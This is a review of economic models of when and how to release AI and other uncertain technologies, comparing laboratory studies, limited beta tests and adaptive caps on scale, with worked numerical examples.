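A pessimist should learn from use only if no good laboratory study is available. For the pessimist at p = 0.3 who can release the technology and withdraw it again, release is worth 0.43, but waiting for a perfect laboratory study is worth 0.63, because the study supplies the same information without the first-period loss. Waiting is better as long as the study would find an existing harm at least 76 percent of the time (own arithmetic). Gans writes that laboratory work could be the cheapest way to learn, and he recommends looking for ways to make it more precise.

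### What a laboratory can miss

The practical argument for release therefore depends on the factual claim that laboratories will miss much of the harm that matters. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article for general readers, the harms from misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without real deployment. The summary concludes that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it. Otherwise, society has to push forward unless it is "really worried". In the running example, that means a probability of harm above 0.388 if release is reversible, and above 0.286 if it is permanent.

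Gans explains that laboratory results carry over to the outside world when the process under study works the same way in both places. A drug acts on the body in a trial much as it does after approval, and a building material bears the same load on a test bench as in a house. Pre-market screening is common for such products, and he accepts that it could also cover AI used in those fields.

He expects screening to work less well where the effects of AI depend on how people respond to it, since people respond differently and change their behaviour over time. Researchers in a laboratory can find a system's direct effects on the people they study, but they cannot easily find what economists call equilibrium effects, which arise when many people adopt a system and everyone else adjusts. For example, they might establish that an AI model writes a good job application, but not what employers will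 do once every application is equally good.

Short studies can overstate or understate harm. Gans gives the example of generative AI in schools, which may reduce students' motivation by making them harder to assess, but may also give them new and more personal ways of learning in the long run. A short study could detect the loss of motivation but miss the later benefits, and so delay a system that does no harm overall. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour more broadly after release.

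These examples are plausible, but the article doesn't estimate how often laboratories miss a harm that use later reveals. The argument is also much stronger for some harms than for others. Researchers can't reproduce a labour market in a laboratory, so use may be the only good source of evidence on lost jobs. But they can test a model's skill at cyberattacks before its release, though they may learn less about how many people would misuse it.

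Even if use is the best source of evidence, a government may allow too little of it. Gans notes that countries can learn from adoption elsewhere. Each therefore has a reason to let others go first, and in most settings they learn less as a result than would be best for all of them together.

### Reducing the harm instead of learning about it

A planner can also prepare for harm before knowing whether it will occur. Gans compares such preparations to insurance. Governments could spend more on education and social security in case AI replaces workers, or on cybersecurity in case criminals misuse it. They could build a library of historical records with tamper-proof time stamps, so that people could later recognise documents and recordings that AI had doctored. They could also license private regulators, an idea he takes from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Governments would set the required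 outcomes, and companies would have to buy oversight from competing licensed firms. He hopes these firms would respond to new harms faster than a public authority.

All of these policies lower d, the damage that a harmful technology does, and so generally make adoption more attractive. They also make discovering the harm less valuable, because the discovery would spare society less damage. Gans therefore finds that harm mitigation and faster adoption for the sake of learning are substitutes when learning comes from use.

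Suppose that mitigation lowers d from 4 to 2.5 in the running example, with p = 0.2 and reversible adoption. The value of the information from a full release falls from 0.54 to 0.27. The draft's conclusion that mitigation would "lower the rate of AI adoption" in this case holds only for the part of the incentive that comes from learning. The total value of a full release, however, rises from 0.92 to 1.22, and the highest probability at which the planner should release rises from 0.388 to 0.559 (own arithmetic).

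For a permanent technology that the planner can study in a laboratory, Gans finds the opposite relation, because lower damage gives the planner less reason to wait. At d = 4, a study with more than a 37 percent chance of finding the harm justifies a one-period wait. At d = 2.5, even a perfect study does not, because waiting for it is worth 0.72 and releasing at once is worth 0.95.

Learning that a technology is harmful also helps more if society has an alternative to switch to. Gans notes that governments moved industry from chlorofluorocarbons to other refrigerants, and from leaded to unleaded petrol, although the replacements cost more at the time. In nuclear power, by contrast, heavy-water designs were probably safer but fell behind after the United States Navy used light-water reactors in its submarines and private companies followed.

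The article on adoption concludes that governments should fund AI architectures that the market neglects, in case the leading one turns out to be harmful. In the model in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, however, a planner may do better to put more scientists to work on the leading technology, so that it becomes good enough to be worth using despite its harm.

### The speed of discovery and withdrawal

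The main weakness of the argument for release is its assumption that, in the reversible case, wide use reveals any harm within one period and the planner then stops the use before the next. The argument needs both steps to work. Gans calls the first a key assumption, but says that use need not fully settle whether the technology is harmful, as long as a period with no observed harm would persuade the planner to continue. That is correct, but the range of cases in which a pessimist should release shrinks quickly as discovery becomes less certain.

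Let q be the chance that a period of full use reveals an existing harm and the planner then ends it. A full release is worth (1 + δ)(b − pd) + δpq(d − b), and it is better than never releasing when p is below the cutoff in the second column.

| Chance q that harm is found and stopped in time | Highest p for a full release | Value of a full release at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
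| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.92 |

*Running example (own arithmetic).*

In this calculation, failing to notice a harm and failing to stop it are equally bad, since people keep using a harmful technology in both cases. A laboratory study with detection chance s is worth 0.18 + 0.54s at p = 0.2. If the planner must choose between learning from the study and learning from a full release, waiting is therefore better only when s exceeds q by more than 0.37. Acemoglu and Lensman's disagreement with Gans then depends on the difference between s and q, and neither article estimates these probabilities.

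There are reasons to expect q to be well below one. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some side effects become visible only after enough time has passed, however many people use the technology. A company that has published a model's files can't recall them. Social media may have both problems. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) mentions the widespread concern that it damages children's mental health, and adds that regulators have no simple solution because the platforms are everywhere. A short laboratory test could miss this harm, but it is a poor example of one that wide use reveals quickly and a government can then end.

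The model also limits the damage in the first period to d, which is four times the benefit in the running example. If d were forty times the benefit, the cutoff for a reversible release would fall from 0.388 to 0.046, even with certain discovery and immediate withdrawal. Learning from use makes sense only for harms that society can tolerate once. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies the opposite case, an irreversible loss of human control over AI. By the time anyone observed such a loss, it would be too late to decide whether to continue. Gans does not claim otherwise, and writes mainly about harms that resemble those of earlier information technology.

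His commentary recommends a more cautious policy than his model implies. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* calls for more small-scale experiments, to identify harms while they can still be limited, and for ways to make adoption easier to reverse. The case for reversibility follows from the model, where it is worth 0.49 at p = 0.2, but the case for small experiments does not. If adoption is reversible, the best choice in the model is full release or none, and if it is permanent, the smallest release that is ever worthwhile in the running example covers about 41 percent of possible use (own arithmetic). Small experiments do badly because the chance of discovery is proportional to use, so a trial with 1 percent of possible use would find an existing harm only 1 percent of the time. They become attractive if a small, closely watched group can reveal much more than its share of use implies.

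## The case for testing on a limited group before release

Small trials are nearly worthless in Gans's model, but *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a small group can reveal much more about a technology's harm than its share of use would suggest. Under that assumption, a planner who expects wide release to do more harm than good should first let part of the population use the technology, then release it to everyone or withdraw it, depending on the results.

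The paper distinguishes this kind of beta test from red-teaming, in which hired experts search for a system's weaknesses, and cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release in April 2026, as a recent example. Financial regulators have used a similar procedure since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted it.

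### The planner's problem

The model has N identical households and two periods, the short run and the long run. Each user gains u per period from an AI system. The system may harm its users, for example by manipulating them into bad decisions. It may also harm everyone else, for example by polarising public opinion, and each additional user adds the same amount of this external harm to every household.

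The size of each harm is φ², where φ measures how far the system departs from what people want, so a departure in either direction is harmful. Before the test, the planner's best guess for φ is zero, so the expected harm equals the variance of φ, σ². This means σ² measures both the expected harm and what Guerreiro and colleagues call uncertainty.

The long-run harm per user is φ². The short-run harm per user also includes a random error that averages zero, so the harm to the first users is an imprecise estimate of the long-run harm.

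One more user brings an expected net loss per period of

c = σᵢ² + (N + χ)σₑ² − u.

Here σᵢ² is the expected harm to the user, and σₑ² is the expected harm the user causes each household. χ is 1 if the developer suffers the external harm as a household does, and 0 otherwise. If c is positive, a planner who could learn nothing would forbid all use.

A test on n users yields information with probability

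π(n) = (n/κ)^α for n below κ, and 1 from there on.

κ is the size of the smallest group that is certain to yield information. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the more likely a small group is to yield information. With α = 0.5, a group of κ/4 users has a 50% chance of yielding information.

If the test yields information, the planner revises the estimate of harm, then releases the system to all N households if its expected value is now positive and withdraws it otherwise. Let G be the average long-run value per household of this choice, counting withdrawal as zero. If the test yields no information, the estimate doesn't change and the system stays out of use.

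Guerreiro and colleagues give the long run a weight of β and the short run a weight of 1 − β. When c is positive, the expected value of a test on n users is then

−(1 − β)cn + β(n/κ)^α GN,

for n up to κ. The first term is the expected loss during the test, and the second is the value of the information.

### How large the test should be

The best size depends on a benefit-cost ratio of information:

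Λ = βG / [(1 − β)c].

The numerator is the weighted long-run gain per household from an informed decision. The denominator is the weighted short-run loss from admitting one more test user. Dividing the value of the test by (1 − β)c leaves Λ(n/κ)^α N − n. The planner should enlarge the test until one more user adds as much information, in these units, as that user costs:

(αΛN/κ) × (n/κ)^(α − 1) = 1.

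Solving for n gives

n = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

or κ, if the formula gives a larger number. Beyond κ, more test users add to the expected loss without adding information.

If α = 0.5, N = 1 and κ = 0.2, the formula reduces to n = 1.25Λ². Here n is the share of the population tested, and a test on 20 percent of people is certain to give information. When the ratio Λ is 0.2, the test covers 5 percent of people and has a 50 percent chance of giving information. When Λ is 0.4, the test covers 20 percent and is certain to give it. Doubling the ratio quadruples the size of the test, up to the limit of 20 percent.

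If the expected loss from a short-run release to everyone is set at 1, the 5 percent test has an expected loss of 0.05 and yields information worth 0.10. As long as the best test is smaller than κ, its information is worth 1/α times its expected loss, or twice that loss here (this report's calculation).

These results apply only if c is positive. If c is zero or negative, which Guerreiro and colleagues call low uncertainty, the planner should skip the test and release the system to everyone. A full release then brings an expected gain immediately, provides at least as much information as any test, and lets the planner withdraw the system later. If uncertainty is high, the planner should test first.

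Just above the break-even point, the expected loss per test user is very small and the ratio is very large, so the planner abruptly cuts the first-period release from the whole population to κ. As the expected harm rises further, the test stays at that size for a while and then shrinks. A developer left to itself would follow a similar rule but test on more people, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

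### The running example with a contained test

At p = 0.3, a period of full use has an expected value of −0.2, so there is a case for testing first. Suppose a test on 20 percent of possible use is certain to reveal the harm if it exists. The test has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The 70 percent chance of safe use by everyone in the second period is worth 0.63, as before. The test is therefore worth 0.63 − 0.04 = 0.59 if the planner can end the test users' access.

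If the test users are locked in and the technology proves harmful, they keep using it in the second period at a net loss of 3 per unit. The expected discounted loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.16, which lowers the value of the test to 0.43. A full release that the planner could reverse is also worth 0.43, so at this probability, locking in a fifth of the users reduces expected value as much as exposing everybody for one period.

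| Probability of harm p | Full release, reversible | 20% test, reversible | Full release, permanent | 20% test, users locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.41 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.38 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | −0.06 | 0.42 | −1.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | −0.55 | 0.25 | −1.90 | −0.02 |

*Running example, if either a 20 percent test or a full release is certain to reveal an existing harm (own arithmetic).*

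If use is reversible, the optimist at p = 0.2 should release at once, as in Gans's model, because a test would give up the first-period gain from the other 80 percent. The pessimist's choice changes much more, since a reversible full release is worth trying only up to p = 0.388, but a reversible 20 percent test is worth trying up to 0.647.

Both cutoffs follow from the benefit-cost ratio. In the running example, δ replaces β/(1 − β), and the ratio is 0.9(1 − p)/(4p − 1). A full release exposes everyone, so it is worthwhile for a pessimist only if the ratio exceeds 1. A sure test on a fifth of the population risks a fifth of the loss from a full release, so it is worthwhile as long as the ratio exceeds 0.2.

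A test of this kind also compares well with laboratory work. At p = 0.3, waiting for a study is better than the reversible test only if the study would detect an existing harm more than 95 percent of the time. If the test users would be locked in, that threshold falls to just over 75 percent (own arithmetic).

### How much the first users reveal

Guerreiro and colleagues find that in the high-uncertainty regime some testing is always better than none, however harmful the planner expects the technology to be. This follows from their assumption that α is below 1, which makes the slope of (n/κ)^α infinite as n approaches zero. The information gained from the first users is therefore always worth more than the expected harm of exposing them. Applying the formula to the running example, with α = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, shows the size of this effect.

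| Probability of harm p | Ratio Λ | Best test | Chance of information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.15 | 20% | 100% | 0.59 |
| 0.52 | 0.40 | 20% | 100% | 0.22 |
| 0.647 | 0.20 | 5% | 50% | 0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.8% | 20% | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.15% | 9% | 0.004 |

*Best reversible test in the running example (own arithmetic).*

Even a planner who is 90 percent sure that the technology is harmful should let about one person in 700 try it. But the gain is only 0.004, or 0.4 percent of the benefit from one period of full use, and any real test also has fixed costs, such as staff, monitoring and legal work, that don't depend on the number of users. The model omits these costs. According to a footnote, including them would create a range of systems that the planner should neither release nor test. In the example, a fixed cost of 0.02 rules out testing once p exceeds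 about 0.79.

The value of α matters as much as the fact that it is below 1. As α approaches zero, a test on a handful of people becomes certain to yield information. In the September 2024 revision of an earlier working paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assumed this for simplicity, treating tests of any size as equally informative, and left the effect of size to an appendix. A planner would then want the smallest test possible, but there might be no best size, because a still smaller test would always do better.

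At the other extreme, when α = 1, information is proportional to the size of the test. The planner should then test on the full κ or on nobody. If κ is also the whole population, a pessimist chooses between full release and none, as in Gans's reversible case. The disagreement over small tests is therefore about the values of α and κ, which Guerreiro and colleagues do not estimate.

They also assume that the planner can tell a test that failed from a test that found no harm. In Gans's model, the two can look the same. If the 5 percent test at p = 0.647 has a 50 percent chance of revealing an existing harm, but otherwise looks the same as a test of a harmless technology, a result showing no harm lowers the probability of harm only to 0.48. That is far above the 0.25 at which the planner would release. The planner therefore forbids use whatever the result, and the test only adds an expected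 loss of 0.08. At p = 0.647, no test of any size would then be better than not testing, and the 20 percent test would only break even (own arithmetic).

This problem is an instance of a more general result in economics. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, report that Radner and Stiglitz found in 1984 that, under assumptions that seemed very broad, the first bit of information a decision-maker acquires has no value. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, gives the usual intuition that a little information seldom shifts beliefs enough to change the decision.

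Whitmeyer then argues that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. A little information is worth having if the decision-maker gets the most useful information of that amount, but almost always worthless if they get the least useful. For the pessimist at p = 0.3, a 5 percent chance of learning the whole truth is worth 0.03, while a hint that moves p to either 0.27 or 0.33 is worth nothing. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a small test is like the first case, with a small chance of news good enough to act on.

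Some evidence on small tests comes from software companies, which test changes by showing different versions of a product to random groups of users. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) considers a change that a firm expects to be slightly bad and would drop without a test. It uses a tail index t, which is lower when extreme outcomes are more common. The value of a small test on n users grows roughly in line with n^((t − 1)/2), which has the same form as the information function in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, with (t − 1)/2 in place of α. The first users add a lot of value if t is below 3 and almost none if it is above 3. Azevedo and colleagues estimated t at between 1 and 2 from about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would correspond to an α between 0 and 0.5 (own arithmetic).

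This is weaker support for testing a dangerous technology than it seems. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating from Bing, where the average experiment had about 20 million users. More importantly, small tests are worthwhile at Bing because a few changes turn out far better than expected, and even a noisy test can detect them. A technology withheld for fear of harm has no such upside, because it is worth at most u per user, even if the harm is zero. Its extreme outcomes are all harmful, and discovering one only confirms the decision to withhold.

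A small test that can expose rare and extreme harm is more useful to a planner who would otherwise release the system than to one who would not. Yet Guerreiro and colleagues advise the first planner to skip the test, arguing that society can withdraw the system after one period. That advice is sound only if society can bear one period of the worst outcome and their estimate of expected harm already gives that outcome its proper weight.

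How much a group reveals also depends on who is in it, but households in the model are identical, so only their number matters there. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) compares AI systems with new drugs and recommends testing them with the populations they are likely to affect most. Such a group might show a harm that a larger random sample would miss, which would mean a lower κ in the model. The group would also bear more of the harm. The article concedes that researchers would still decide which communities take part and on what terms.

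### When the test cannot be undone

The results so far hold only if the planner can withdraw the system after the first period. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which β = 0. In that case, the planner should release every system whose expected value is at least zero and forbid all others.

β is the weight on the long run. Setting it to zero makes the benefit-cost ratio of testing zero, so nobody tests, because there is no later period in which to use the results. Waiting loses its value for the same reason. A society that cannot withdraw a technology still has a future in which it can refuse to admit more users or release something it had held back, so its β is above zero.

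In the running example, at p = 0.2, the β = 0 rule recommends a permanent release to everyone, which is worth 0.38, while a sure test on 20 percent is worth 0.65 even with its users locked in. At p = 0.3, the rule forbids all use, which is worth zero, while the same test is worth 0.43. The test is better than a permanent full release whenever p is above 0.149, and better than a permanent ban whenever p is below 0.491 (own arithmetic). The rule gives the right answer only outside that range.

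The rule would be correct for a planner who had to make one final choice between release and a ban. Arrow and Fisher's planner can still develop the land later, so the paper does not settle whether society should test a technology it cannot withdraw. In the running example, the answer depends on how many people the test would lock in. At p = 0.3, the permanent loss from a test that is sure to reveal the harm would outweigh the value of what the planner learned if the test had to cover more than about 62 percent of possible use (own arithmetic).

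### Deciding after the test

In this model, a successful test reduces the planner's uncertainty but does not eliminate it. Expected harm after the test is the square of the new best estimate of φ plus the remaining variance, so the planner may be right to withdraw a system even after a mild result. Guerreiro and colleagues make this point about a developer, and the planner's rule has the same form.

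Suppose a system does only external harm, the planner breaks even when the expected value of φ² is 1, and the variance of φ before the test is 1.5. After the test, the best estimate of φ is 0.3, which would mean a harm of 0.09 if there were no remaining uncertainty. If the remaining variance is 0.95, the expected harm is 0.09 + 0.95 = 1.04, and the planner should withdraw the system. If the test had lowered the variance to 0.6, the expected harm would be 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69, and the planner should release it.

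Harm grows with the square of the departure from what people want, so large errors in either direction add to the expected harm, even if no one is risk-averse.

When interpreting the test, the planner also assumes that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average. Guerreiro and colleagues include the random error because the full consequences of AI may emerge only over time. But if harm builds up slowly, as it might when students gradually lose a skill, the test will underestimate long-run harm on average. A planner who knew the size of this bias could correct for it, but one who treated the early results as unbiased would release too many harmful systems.

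## The case for raising the scale in steps

Short tests can miss slow harms, and laboratory studies can miss harms that appear only in use, so the planner may have to choose how the scale of use should change over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo ask how a regulator should control that scale over time when the firm running the technology worries less about its harm than society does. They recommend a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as its evidence changes.

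### Evidence at each scale and date

In the model, scale can mean how widely people use a technology or how far a firm has developed it, and it can never fall. What people know depends on the current scale and date. They never know less at a larger scale and a later date. But nobody can say in general whether a large trial last year was more informative than a small one still running today.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow the two sources of evidence to affect each other. For example, a laboratory result might show that some odd complaints from early users were signs of serious harm. Many mathematical models of learning from two sources rule this out by assuming the sources are independent.

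To set the cap, the regulator works out what path of scale they would choose if they ran the technology themselves, using only their own evidence. The firm may then choose any scale up to that path without charge, but may not exceed it. Although the cap is called a "speed limit", it is a maximum scale that changes over time, not a fixed rate of growth.

### A path over three periods

Adding one more period to the running example, with p = 0.2, is enough to show how the cap moves. The regulator can allow no use, 20 percent of possible use, or all of it. Suppose the harm is slow to appear, and the chance that an existing harm has been detected is as follows.

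| Share of possible use | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 20 percent | 0% | 20% | 90% |

*Illustrative chances of discovery.*

A unit of use that starts in period 1 continues for all three periods, with a combined weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A start in period 2 has a weight of 1.71, and a start in period 3 has a weight of 0.81. If a fraction D of harmful technologies is discovered before the unit starts, and the regulator stops those, the expected gain per period is 0.8 − 0.2 × (1 − D) × 3, or 0.2 + 0.6D. The value of each starting date is this gain multiplied by the date's weight.

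| Use starts in | Value per unit, first 20 percent | Value per unit, other 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Period 2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Period 3 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

*Three-period example with permanent use (own arithmetic).*

The cap rises to 20 percent in period 1 because the regulator would learn little by keeping everyone out. In period 2, if there has been no alarm, the probability of harm is 0.17. That is below the 0.25 at which use breaks even, but the cap stays at 20 percent because period 3 will bring much better evidence. If there is no alarm in period 3 either, the probability of harm falls to 0.02 and the cap rises to full use. If an alarm sounds in either period, the cap stays at 20 percent permanently.

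Of a hundred such technologies, eighty are harmless and reach everyone in period 3. Eighteen of the twenty harmful ones stop at 20 percent, and two reach everyone. The plan is worth 0.59, compared with 0.54 for releasing everything at once and 0.53 for keeping everyone out until period 3.

The pause in period 2 depends on the harm being slow to appear. If a 20 percent release had a 60 percent chance of revealing it by period 2, expanding then would be worth 0.96 per unit, and the cap should rise a period earlier.

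### Why the cap works when the firm knows more

A firm usually knows more about its technology than the regulator does, and the regulator may not know how much more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that their cap gives society the best possible worst-case outcome, whatever else the firm might learn. The proof holds for any firm that is less cautious than society. A firm might be less cautious because it ignores harm to others, would keep much of the gain, or is racing competitors.

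One part of the proof shows that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator's own best plan, which is worth 0.59 in the example. The firm might know exactly what the regulator knows, in which case any rule would lead to a path that the regulator could have chosen directly.

It is harder to show that the cap never yields less than this. The firm can't exceed the cap, so we only need to consider what happens when it stays below. Suppose the firm bears half of the damage, so that it gains 1 per unit from a harmless technology and loses 1 from a harmful one. If it believes that the probability of harm is h, holding back a unit for one period is worth 2h − 1 to the firm and 4h − 1 to society. The value to society is never smaller than the value to the firm, so whenever holding back benefits the firm, it benefits society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend this comparison to a firm that holds back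 now to keep its options open later.

The firm's extra knowledge can therefore only help. If by period 3 the firm had privately discovered every harm the regulator missed, it would keep those technologies at 20 percent, and the plan's value would rise from 0.59 to 0.63 (own arithmetic).

### A rule the regulator would keep

A rule that looks best in advance is of little use if the regulator will want to abandon it partway through. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that when the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee, ignoring differences in payments that do not affect anyone's behaviour.

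Other rules that match the guarantee must have the same ceiling and must not penalise the firm for expanding up to it, but they may pay the firm to expand. Suppose the regulator promises a bonus of 1 for expanding from 20 percent to full use in period 3. A firm that has privately discovered harm would lose 0.8 by expanding, so it would expand to collect the bonus, and society would lose 2.4. Once period 3 arrives, the regulator would do better to cancel the bonus. The proof works backwards from the last date and the largest scale, removing such payments at each point until only the cap remains, with no payments attached.

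A firm might also stop early, hoping the regulator will offer easier terms to get it moving again. Under the adaptive cap, the regulator has no reason to offer them, because if a firm that is less cautious than society has stopped, society should want it to stop too.

The theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. It doesn't show that a cap would survive lobbying or a change of government.

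### When only development is informative

The cap developed from a simpler model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which assumes that people learn about a technology only as its scale increases. The regulator then has no reason to hold the scale steady, as in period 2 of the example, because waiting reveals nothing. At each scale, the regulator either lets the firm continue or stops it permanently.

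The best rule in that model is an adaptive quota, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive sandbox. The firm pays nothing to expand up to the quota, and the regulator loosens or tightens it as evidence arrives. In their November 2025 revision, they also show that, whatever the firm learns, the quota does at least as well as any other rule that has the same guarantee and does not switch back and forth between taxing and rewarding expansion.

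They say that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but defend it here because the worst case is natural. In this case, which they call weak optimism, a firm that develops its technology without a disaster becomes just confident enough to continue, while society, with the same information, would stop. This can easily happen when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because most of the time nothing goes wrong.

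Suppose a technology has a 0.6 probability of being harmful, and the firm developing it bears half of any damage. The firm will release it if it thinks the probability of harm is below 0.5, while society's threshold is 0.25. Without further evidence, neither favors release. Suppose the firm then runs a study that would detect an existing harm 40 percent of the time. If the study finds nothing, the probability of harm falls to 0.47 and the firm releases the technology. Averaged over the study's possible results, the firm gains 0.04 per period and society loses 0.68, compared with running no study (own arithmetic).

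Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this to a 2025 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience. They reply that without strict regulation, the prospect of learning should not reassure anyone. In the example, however, society would gain from letting the firm act on its study if the study found more than 78 percent of existing harms.

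### Users who wait for one another

In *Technology Speed Limits*, evidence depends on the current scale but not on how long the technology has been at that scale. A firm that first reaches 20 percent in period 3 knows as much as one that has been at 20 percent since period 1. An early start therefore brings benefits sooner but does not accumulate evidence over time.

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models many small users who each decide when, if ever, to adopt a technology. Adoption is permanent. Everyone who has adopted keeps producing noisy public evidence about whether the technology is good, so doubling the number of users doubles the rate at which evidence accumulates. If the technology is bad, the users themselves bear the loss.

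In this model, a planner has two conflicting reasons to depart from the path that would be best without learning. Adoption today speeds up learning for everyone who decides later, which favours expanding early. But people who wait can use that evidence when they decide, which favours holding back.

The planner requires more confidence to expand as adoption grows. At first there are few users and many people still to decide, so more evidence is very valuable, and the planner expands with less confidence than would be right without learning. Later, most people have already committed and evidence is arriving quickly anyway, so the planner requires more confidence than would be right without learning.

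At each level of adoption, the planner admits more users once public confidence reaches a certain threshold. Adoption grows only when confidence reaches a new high, and otherwise stays the same. In simulations of a good technology, average adoption grows slowly at first, speeds up as evidence accumulates, and slows again when the remaining people have less to gain.

People who decide for themselves take account of the evidence they will receive from others, but not of the evidence they will provide. With x for the share of people who have adopted, r for the discount rate and σ for the noise in the evidence, a person who would gain G from a good technology and lose L from a bad one adopts when the probability that it is good reaches

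βL / [(β − 1)G + βL], where β = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8rσ²/x)].

Waiting is more informative when there is less noise, which brings β closer to 1 and raises the confidence people need before adopting. Suppose 10 percent of people have adopted, the discount rate is 0.1, and the next person would gain 0.9 or lose 0.5. Without learning, that person would adopt at 36 percent confidence. With learning, they wait until they are 44 percent confident if the noise level is 2, or 67 percent confident if it is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

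The two-period running example shows how much value this waiting loses. Suppose use is permanent and reveals harm as in Gans's model, but the harm falls on the users. At p = 0.2, adopting at once is worth 0.38 to each person. Waiting is worth 0.18 + 0.54x, which is more than 0.38 once x exceeds 37 percent, so adoption in the first period stops there. A planner would choose 69 percent. Everyone ends up with 0.38, the same as if nobody could learn anything, while the planner's path is worth 0.43.

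Better evidence makes this problem worse. If a release to 20 percent of people were certain to reveal the harm, and smaller releases had a proportionally smaller chance of doing so, only 7 percent would adopt in the first period. They would still have a 37 percent chance of discovering the harm, and everyone would still end up with 0.38. The planner would admit 20 percent and achieve 0.65 (own arithmetic). Laiho and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, in which learning becomes arbitrarily fast on the planner's path as the noise disappears but remains slow when people decide separately. They also cite empirical studies in which people who could easily learn from others were less likely to adopt early.

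Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap does not solve this problem. It prevents a firm from expanding too fast when others bear the harm, but it cannot make any firm expand faster. Their proof that society gains whenever a firm stays below the cap also concerns a single firm, which learns from its own expansion. With several firms, one might stay below the cap to let the others discover the harm, and society could lose from the delay.

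### Bad technologies with good luck

Expanding after good news also means expanding some bad technologies that happen to look good for a while. Laiho and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. If the probability that a technology is good starts at c and people expand when it reaches y, the chance that a bad technology ever gets that far is

c(1 − y) / [y(1 − c)].

If confidence in a bad technology starts at 80 percent, it has a 44 percent chance of reaching 90 percent at some point and a 4 percent chance of reaching 99 percent (own arithmetic). Adoption is permanent, so users who joined at the peak cannot leave when confidence falls. The planner expands at lower confidence than users deciding separately do, so a bad technology tends to end up with more users under the planner. The planner accepts these mistakes because the evidence is valuable to everyone else.

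### What the cap demands of a regulator

The worst-case guarantee can greatly reduce the technology's value to society when the worst case doesn't occur. In the three-period example, suppose the firm that bears half of the damage already knows whether its technology is harmful. Without a cap, it would immediately release a harmless technology to everyone and never release a harmful one, which would be worth 2.17 to society. With the cap, a harmless technology has to wait until period 3 for full release, and the value falls to 0.95 (own arithmetic). A regulator with good reason to think the firm is well informed might prefer a looser rule, even though its worst case is worse.

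The guarantee also protects the regulator only against uncertainty about the firm. It holds only if the regulator is right about the benefits, the damage and the evidence to expect at each scale and date. In the example, the cap should stay unchanged in period 2 if a 20 percent release has a 90 percent chance of revealing the harm by period 3. If that chance is below 79 percent, the cap should rise to full use in period 2. A regulator would struggle to tell these cases apart in advance, and Koh and Sanguanmoo offer no estimates for any real technology.

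Scale must also be a single quantity that the regulator can measure and limit. For an AI system, it might be the number of users, the computing power used in training or the range of tasks the system may perform without supervision. If the regulator limits only the number of users, a firm could still give the system more dangerous tasks. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open what the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They show that the cap remains the best rule if regulators use the time gained to reduce the harm, provided the regulator's plan allows for this.

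Finally, both lines of research assume that an expansion cannot be reversed. Laiho and colleagues call this assumption crucial and note that models with fully reversible actions reach very different conclusions. They expect many of their results to hold in some form if adoption is partly reversible, but do not study that case. Suppose the regulator in the three-period example could withdraw the technology after an alarm, and full use revealed at least as much as a 20 percent release. The best policy would then be to release it to everyone in period 1, which would be worth at least 1.09, nearly twice the value of the gradual path (own arithmetic).

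## How much waiting, small trials and wide use each reveal

The economists disagree about waiting, testing and release mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn of a technology's harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn of it as time passes. Gans assumes that they learn of it through use, in proportion to how widely the technology is used. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that use by a limited group can reveal as much as use by the whole population. At p = 0.3 in the running example, a planner who expects to learn nothing should forbid the technology, so every positive value in this table comes from what the planner expects to learn.

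| Policy at p = 0.3 | Assumed chance of finding an existing harm | Value | Chance needed to beat a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait one period for a study | 50% | 0.225 | 22% |
| Release to everyone, reversible | 100% | 0.43 | 47% |
| Release to everyone, permanent | 100% | −0.38 | none is enough |
| Test on 20 percent, reversible | 100% | 0.59 | 27% |
| Test on 20 percent, users locked in | 100% | 0.43 | 34% |

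*Running example (own arithmetic).*

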